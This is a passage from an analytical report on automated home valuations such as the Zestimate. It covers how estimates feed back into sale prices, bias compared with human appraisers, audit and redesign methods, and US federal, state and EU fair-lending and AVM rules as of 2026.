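Dávila and Korinek show that even forced sales at very low prices can be efficient if people could have insured against them. They also find that credit limits that depend on prices generally lead to too much borrowing, because each borrower ignores how a forced sale in bad times would reduce what others can borrow. Estimates that are too high could make this worse, so the remedy isn't simply to raise estimates.

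Poor information is another condition that Greenwald and Stiglitz name, and published estimates can improve information. The simulated gains in Pittsburgh count in the Zestimate's favour, but a complete account would weigh them against losses like the neighbour's $640, which the Pittsburgh model leaves out.

### Human appraisers may be worse

A model's faults are a weak argument for going back to human valuations if those are more biased. Engler and Brown say there is convincing evidence that automated valuation models generally discriminate less than appraisers, nearly all of whom are White. In their longer report, Brown and Engler cite a study in which homes in all-White neighbourhoods were appraised at an average of $408,000 more than similar homes in neighbourhoods with no White residents. In another analysis, appraisals were 1.9 times as likely to fall below the contract price in majority-Black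 neighbourhoods. Interviews with appraisers suggest this is partly because some use an area's racial make-up to choose comparable homes.

Engler and Brown also argue that errors in both directions do less damage than appraisers' habit of undervaluing. If two methods are off by 10 percent on average, but one is always too low and the other is too low only half the time, the second produces half as much undervaluation.

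These raw gaps may overstate the appraisers' own bias. In the Federal Housing Finance Agency's data, a gap of 65 percent in low appraisals shrank to 23 percent after controlling for other factors. Still, lenders choosing between an appraiser and a well-tested model may treat Black borrowers more fairly by using the model.

Comparing models with appraisers is less relevant to the Zestimate, which doesn't replace an appraiser. Without the Zestimate, most owners would rely on an agent or their own judgement, and those who aren't selling would have no published valuation. Even when a model does better than appraisers, its provider should still correct an error that it could easily fix.

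When appraisers misjudge different houses for different reasons, their errors partly cancel out once those sales are used to value other houses, although a prejudice they share would not. A model can repeat one mistake on every house in a neighbourhood within days, but its provider can also correct that mistake on every house at once, which no one can do with thousands of appraisers.

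## Testing, redesign and legal duties

An owner can't confirm that a model undervalues their whole street by comparing one Zestimate with one sale price. An auditor has to measure how far the estimates across a neighbourhood differ from the sale prices, and how much the estimates changed those prices.

### Measuring error with frozen estimates

To measure a model's error, an auditor records each home's estimate, the date and the model version before the owner lists the home, then compares the estimate with the sale price. The auditor records the estimate before listing because the asking price soon changes it, and Zillow's history graphs may not preserve the old one.

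The signed percentage error of each sale is

$$e = \frac{z_{\text{before listing}} - p}{p}$$

The average of *e* in a neighbourhood shows whether the model values homes there too low or too high. The average absolute value of *e* also reflects how much *e* varies from home to home. The auditor should calculate both separately for each version of the model, because an error that persists across several versions does the most harm.

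Small neighbourhoods have too few sales for an auditor to measure undervaluation precisely. If the errors have a standard deviation of 15 percent, the 95 percent interval from 25 sales extends about 6 percentage points either side of the average error, so the auditor can't distinguish estimates that are 5 percent too low from estimates that are right. The auditor would need about 70 sales for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent undervaluation, and about 440 for the same chance of detecting a 2 percent one. Most audits would have to combine sales from several years or several similar neighbourhoods.

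Even a precise average understates the problem if people relied on the estimates. In the linear example, the estimate's distance from the underlying value is

$$v - z = \frac{p - z}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose frozen estimates average $192,000 and the homes sell for $200,000 on average. The estimates are then $9,400 below the underlying value if reliance is 0.15 and $16,000 below it if reliance is 0.5.

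### Measuring influence

Zillow could measure reliance by hiding its estimates for a random tenth of homes. An auditor could then compare the typical gap between estimate and sale price for those homes with the gap for the rest. In the linear example, gaps of 10 percent with hidden estimates and 8.5 percent with visible ones would mean a reliance of 0.15, because showing the estimates shrank the gap by 15 percent. Comparing the two groups' average prices would not be enough. If the estimates are right on average, high ones raise some prices and low ones reduce others, so the averages match however much people rely on the estimates.

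A more direct experiment would raise a random half of the estimates by 2 percent and lower the rest by 2 percent. At a reliance of 0.15, the two groups' prices would differ by 0.6 percent. If prices typically differ by 10 percent from what a home's records predict, the experiment would need about 8,700 sales to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Zillow could collect that many sales nationally, but not in one neighbourhood.

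The obvious objection is that the site would knowingly publish altered figures. On a $250,000 home, shifting the estimate by 2 percent changes the expected sale price by about $750. Zillow could avoid most of this objection by introducing its next model revision in random order, so that some homes get the new estimate a month before others. Every home would then have an estimate that the company was willing to publish anyway.

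An experiment can also measure effects on people outside the sale. Zillow could randomly assign neighbourhoods to display all estimates, half of them or none. If homes with hidden estimates sold for different prices in the half-visible neighbourhoods than in those with none visible, the difference would be a spillover from the neighbours' estimates. The site would have to hide a home's estimate from everyone, because varying the display by user, as Redfin's flood-score experiment did, would let a seller see an estimate that the buyer couldn't.

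Outsiders can't run these experiments, so they have to wait for the provider to change its model, as Malik and Manzoor did.

### What outsiders cannot see

Researchers who copy Zestimates from Zillow's website still don't know all the sales used to calculate each estimate or which buyers looked at it. In Texas, they also lack the sale prices.

Lenders' models are even harder to check, because their estimates don't appear on a public site. Lenders themselves struggle to check the models that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use to waive appraisals. Many commenters on a federal rule for automated valuation models (AVMs) said that the two companies treat their data and testing as proprietary (*Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, Federal Register, 2024). One commenter wanted borrowers to receive any valuation used to grant a waiver, but the agencies that wrote the rule considered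 this outside its scope. Other federal rules generally entitle applicants for a first mortgage to a copy of the lender's written valuation, including one from an AVM, but not to an explanation of the method.

Appraisal data are also limited. In October 2023 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) published a 5 percent sample of appraisals from 2013 to 2021. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA 2023) wanted the full dataset, which would give neighbourhood audits far more appraisals to work with. FHFA researchers studying low appraisals had an average of about 160 purchase appraisals per census tract, and a 5 percent sample would have left them about eight.

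### Changing what the site shows

Malik and Manzoor discuss several ways for platforms to correct a model's overconfidence, and conclude that all of them make estimates less visible to buyers and sellers. They doubt that platforms will adopt these corrections, because platforms earn money from advertising and, in some cases, from buying homes themselves. Zillow no longer buys homes, so the advertising incentive matters more in its case.

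The mildest change is to widen the range around the estimate. Malik and Manzoor found that reliance varies with the width of the displayed range, so the range probably affects behaviour. A provider could undo the effect of reliance on the measured error by dividing that error by 1 − α, where α is the reliance. At a reliance of 0.15, the average range of 17.3 percent would widen to 20.4 percent. An estimate of $315,000 would then have a range of about $283,000 to $347,000, instead of $288,000 to $342,000. At a reliance of 0.5, the range would double.

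In their model, if people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000, doubling the house-price model's stated error from $10,000 to $20,000 cuts the weight people give its estimate from 0.5 to 0.2. Real buyers may ignore the error range and remember only the estimate. Widening the range also doesn't correct estimates that are consistently too low, because the range is still centred on the low estimate.

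The main drawback for the publisher is that wide ranges make its site look less accurate than its rivals. Zillow still widened its ranges in June 2021.

Hiding the most doubtful estimates goes further, since people can't rely on a number they never see. The difficulty is deciding which ones to hide. From Malik and Manzoor's equation for the error in sale prices, showing an estimate makes prices more accurate if

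$$\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_e} < \sqrt{\frac{c\,(2-\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

where σ*_z* is the estimate's typical error, σ*ₑ* is people's own, and *c* is again 1/6. At a reliance of 0.15, the site should hide an estimate only if its typical error is more than 1.43 times people's own. At a reliance of 0.5 the threshold falls to 0.71.

In the two invented neighbourhoods from the comparison of sellers' errors, this ratio is 0.75 in the richer one (6 percent divided by 8 percent) and 0.6 in the poorer one (12 percent divided by 20 percent). If reliance is 0.5 in both, the site should hide the estimates in the richer neighbourhood and show them in the poorer one. A rule that hid every estimate with a typical error above 10 percent would do the reverse, and take information from the people who need it most.

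This calculation leaves out the neighbours' interests, which could justify hiding more estimates. The publisher has a commercial reason to hide fewer, because owners visit the site to look up their homes. However, hiding bad estimates could improve the provider's accuracy figures if the provider excluded those homes from them.

### Changing what the model learns

A provider could give less weight to sales in which people relied heavily on the estimate. But most US homes have a Zestimate, so ignoring those sales would leave little to learn from. Subtracting the estimate's influence would let the provider keep them. In the linear example, the corrected price is

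$$\hat v = \frac{p - \alpha z}{1-\alpha}$$

If a house with an estimate of $310,000 sells for $301,500 and reliance is 0.15, the corrected price equals the underlying value of $300,000.

The table applies this correction to a model that makes the same $10,000 mistake at every retraining.

| Reliance | Estimate too low, no correction | Estimate too low, corrected | Sale price too low, no correction | Sale price too low, corrected |
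|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | $11,765 | $10,000 | $1,765 | $1,500 |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The correction stops the mistake from building up, but each new estimate is still $10,000 too low. The correction saves sellers $5,000 where reliance is high and only $265 where it is average.

The correction also requires an accurate measurement of reliance. If the provider assumed 0.5 for the $301,500 sale when the true figure was 0.15, it would correct the price to $293,000, which is $7,000 too low. Correcting prices also increases their random variation, by about 18 percent at a reliance of 0.15 and by 100 percent at 0.5, although averaging many sales reduces this problem.

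A publisher may have a reason to make this correction, because it cuts the measured error from $10,000 to $5,000 in the example with a reliance of 0.5. Zillow knows which estimates it displayed, but a company that sells AVMs to lenders would need Zillow's records to make the same correction.

Relying on older sales is a cruder alternative. Malik and Manzoor note that this would make the feedback loop too slow to matter in practice. But the estimates would lag behind the market. If prices rise by 6 percent a year and the comparables are on average nine months older, estimates that don't adjust for the trend will be about 4.5 percent lower.

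Adding data on a home's condition can remove the cause of a repeated mistake. On the street described earlier, renovated houses sell for $140,000 and unrenovated ones for $80,000, and every estimate made without condition data is off by $30,000. If software that rates photographs identifies the condition correctly for four houses in five, the best estimate is $128,000 for a house that it rates as renovated and $92,000 for one that it doesn't. The average error then falls to $19,200.

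Publishers want more accurate estimates, so they have a stronger reason to add data on the condition of homes than to make any of the other changes. The main difficulty is getting photographs of homes that aren't for sale. Owners can upload their own, but those with new kitchens are more likely to do so. Better data may not close the gap between neighbourhoods, since the Urban Institute still found one after controlling for condition. If greater accuracy leads people to trust a model more, its remaining mistakes will have a larger effect on prices.

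### The federal rule for lenders' models

Congress ordered quality-control standards for AVMs in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis. Six federal agencies adopted the final rule in August 2024, and it took effect on October 1, 2025. It applies to mortgage originators, who are mainly lenders and brokers, and to secondary market issuers, who package mortgages into securities. They must have policies and controls to ensure that their AVMs meet five standards:

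1. The estimates justify a high level of confidence.
2. Nobody can manipulate the data.
3. The institution seeks to avoid conflicts of interest.
4. The institution tests and reviews random samples.
5. The use of the model complies with nondiscrimination laws.

The first four come from the Dodd-Frank Act. The agencies added the fifth. Mayer Brown explains that it creates a separate duty to have controls against discrimination, although the nondiscrimination laws already applied.

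The rule doesn't prescribe how to meet the standards. It sets no minimum sample size or maximum error and doesn't require results by neighbourhood, so a lender could test its model's overall accuracy and miss a street that the model always undervalues. Some commenters wanted more guidance on the fifth standard, and several proposed an independent body to test AVMs. The agencies replied that such bodies could be useful but left institutions to decide whether to work with them. The rule's flexibility suits small lenders and changing technology but makes its effect hard to predict.

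In July 2026, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), the FHFA's page on the rule, still gave the original effective date and listed no amendment. But the fifth standard has become weaker in practice because federal agencies now interpret the laws it refers to more narrowly.

### Estimates the rule does not cover

The rule applies to certain uses of a model rather than to the model itself.

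| Use of a model | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Deciding on a mortgage or home-equity loan | Yes |
| Cutting an owner's existing credit line | Yes |
| Waiving an appraisal | Yes, to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, not the lender |
| Monitoring the value of homes behind existing loans | No |
| Checking a completed appraisal | No |
| Publishing estimates on a website | No |
| Assessing homes for property tax | No |
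| Making an instant cash offer | No |

Some commenters wanted the rule to cover the valuation of a person's main home for any purpose. The agencies refused because the statute defines an AVM by its use in mortgage lending and securitisation, and because a broader rule would cost more. The statutory argument is strong, since the definition names only mortgage originators and secondary market issuers. Covering the Zestimate would probably require a new law. The agencies also declined to regulate the companies that build AVMs, for the same reason. They expect lenders to get the help they need from their suppliers.

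The rule doesn't address a model's influence on prices, even for lenders. A provider could meet the first standard partly because its estimates had influenced the sale prices used to test them.

Owners have had little success challenging published estimates in court. In *Patel v. Zillow* (2019), Illinois homeowners argued that low Zestimates had scared off buyers. A federal appeals court rejected their claims and treated the Zestimate as an opinion about value. Malik and Manzoor recommend that policymakers monitor and regulate such algorithmic pricing.

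### How disparate impact works

Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Claimants don't have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that people can bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home sales and mortgage lending.

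Under Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulations, a claim has three stages. Suppose a lender's model values homes below the contract price for 12 percent of buyers in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 6 percent elsewhere. A buyer would first have to prove that the model causes a disparity for Black borrowers. The lender would then have to prove that it needs the model for a legitimate purpose, such as checking that each home is worth enough to cover the loan. The buyer could still win by showing that a less discriminatory model would serve that purpose.

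Audits of several models on the same data matter most at the third stage. In San Antonio, two models with nearly the same typical error differed widely in how much their predictions depended on the type of neighbourhood. A lender choosing between two such models would have trouble arguing that it needed the one that depended more on neighbourhood type.

The doctrine is much less useful to neighbours. In *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that a claim under the Fair Housing Act requires a direct relation between the violation and the injury, and that foreseeable harm alone isn't enough. The lender's decision affects a borrower with a low valuation directly, but it affects a neighbour only after the borrower's purchase closes at a lower price and that price reduces the neighbour's valuation.

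### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Federal agencies then began removing it and other measures against housing discrimination from their rules.

| Agency | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HUD and the White House budget office | End the appraisal-equity task force's core policies | Announced July 2025 |
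| Justice Department | Remove disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money | Final, December 2025 |
| HUD | Remove its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act | Proposed January 2026 |
| FHFA | Repeal its fair-lending rule | In force since March 9, 2026 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Remove disparate impact from its credit rules | In force since July 21, 2026 |
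| HUD | Remove disparate impact from its rules for recipients of its funding | Proposed August 2026 |

The PAVE task force began under President Biden and dealt with bias in home appraisals. *HUD and OMB Effectively Disband the PAVE Task Force* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) reports that the announcement effectively disbanding it cited executive orders on diversity programmes and the cost of living. HUD (2025) said that ending related policies would reduce regulatory burden and expand access to home ownership. HUD also decided to prioritise complaints of intentional discrimination, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (National Apartment Association, 2026).

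In its January proposal, HUD (2026) argues that its Fair Housing Act regulations are unnecessary because case law keeps developing and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD is right about deference. It also claims that the regulations presume discrimination whenever outcomes differ between groups, but this is hard to reconcile with its own summary of the regulations, under which a practice can be lawful if it is sufficiently justified.

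The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, wants HUD to keep the regulations, which it considers an effective and well-established way to fight practices that only appear neutral. NFHA's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), which other organisations also signed, urges HUD not to finalise the proposal. Removing the regulations would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, so private claims could continue. But lenders and borrowers would lose a written standard, and HUD would have less reason to investigate models whose harm is unintentional.

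HUD's August proposal concerns Title VI, a civil-rights law for programmes that receive federal money. HUD (2026) argues on constitutional grounds that an organisation has to measure outcomes by race to avoid liability, and may then feel pressure to treat people differently by race to even out those outcomes. This is a serious objection to raising estimates only in Black neighbourhoods. It is a weaker objection to adding data on the condition of houses, or to choosing an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, because the same method then applies to every house. Comments on this proposal closed on October 9, 2026.

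The CFPB's change to Regulation B has already taken effect. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the CFPB removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, and that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the bureau reasoned that the act lacks the wording that supports such claims under some other laws.

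NFHA and three other organisations sued the CFPB in May 2026, arguing that the act does permit such claims and that the bureau exceeded its authority. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the justices may well side with the bureau because of the act's wording. A mortgage borrower could still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act.

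The FHFA's repeal of its 2024 rule affects Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which use models to decide whether to waive appraisals. The rule had made their boards responsible for considering fair-lending compliance and had required plans to help underserved communities. The FHFA argues in the Federal Register (2026) that the rule was unnecessary, duplicated other laws and could conflict with the administration's policies. Most commenters opposed the repeal, many because they expected underserved communities to lose the benefits of the plans.

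The FHFA replies that the fair-lending laws still apply and that it can still examine the companies and demand reports. It adds, correctly, that HUD and the CFPB are the main enforcers of those laws. But both agencies are withdrawing from work on unintentional discrimination, so their role offers limited reassurance on this point.

### State and European law

State law can fill part of the gap. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. NFHA (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil-rights protections, including in housing and lending. State attorneys general also have a role in enforcing the federal AVM rule. A lender that operates nationally therefore still has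 reason to test its model for disparate impact, even if federal examiners don't ask about it.

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 contains a similar doctrine. It bans indirect discrimination in services available to the public, including housing, unless the practice has an objective justification. Cases can be hard to prove because several member states collect little data on ethnicity. The Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 requires reliable standards for valuing homes in mortgage lending, and the AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't mention house valuation, so a website's published estimates would probably fall outside that category.

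### A study of public appraisal data

Congress has taken a small step towards better data. The *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, a broad law on housing affordability, was enacted on July 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparison of Selected Versions of H.R. 6644* (2026). Section 704, the Appraisal Modernization Act, requires the GAO, the audit office of Congress, to study whether a public database of appraisals is feasible.

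According to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Provisions Included in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), the GAO will consider the database's benefits, costs, practical problems and privacy risks. A version of the bill on BillTrack50 also lists the question of whether the FHFA, the CFPB or another agency should run it. Privacy is a difficulty because a detailed appraisal is easy to match to an address and so to the people who live there.

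A full database could help with both testing and redesign. Appraisers record a home's condition and the comparable sales they chose, so researchers could check for undervaluation by neighbourhood, and model builders could add some of the condition data they lack. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) recommends robust implementation of the act. But the law requires only a study, and Congress or an agency would have to create the database. Appraisal records also wouldn't show which Zestimate the buyer and seller had seen, and they would leave out homes bought for cash or with an appraisal waiver.
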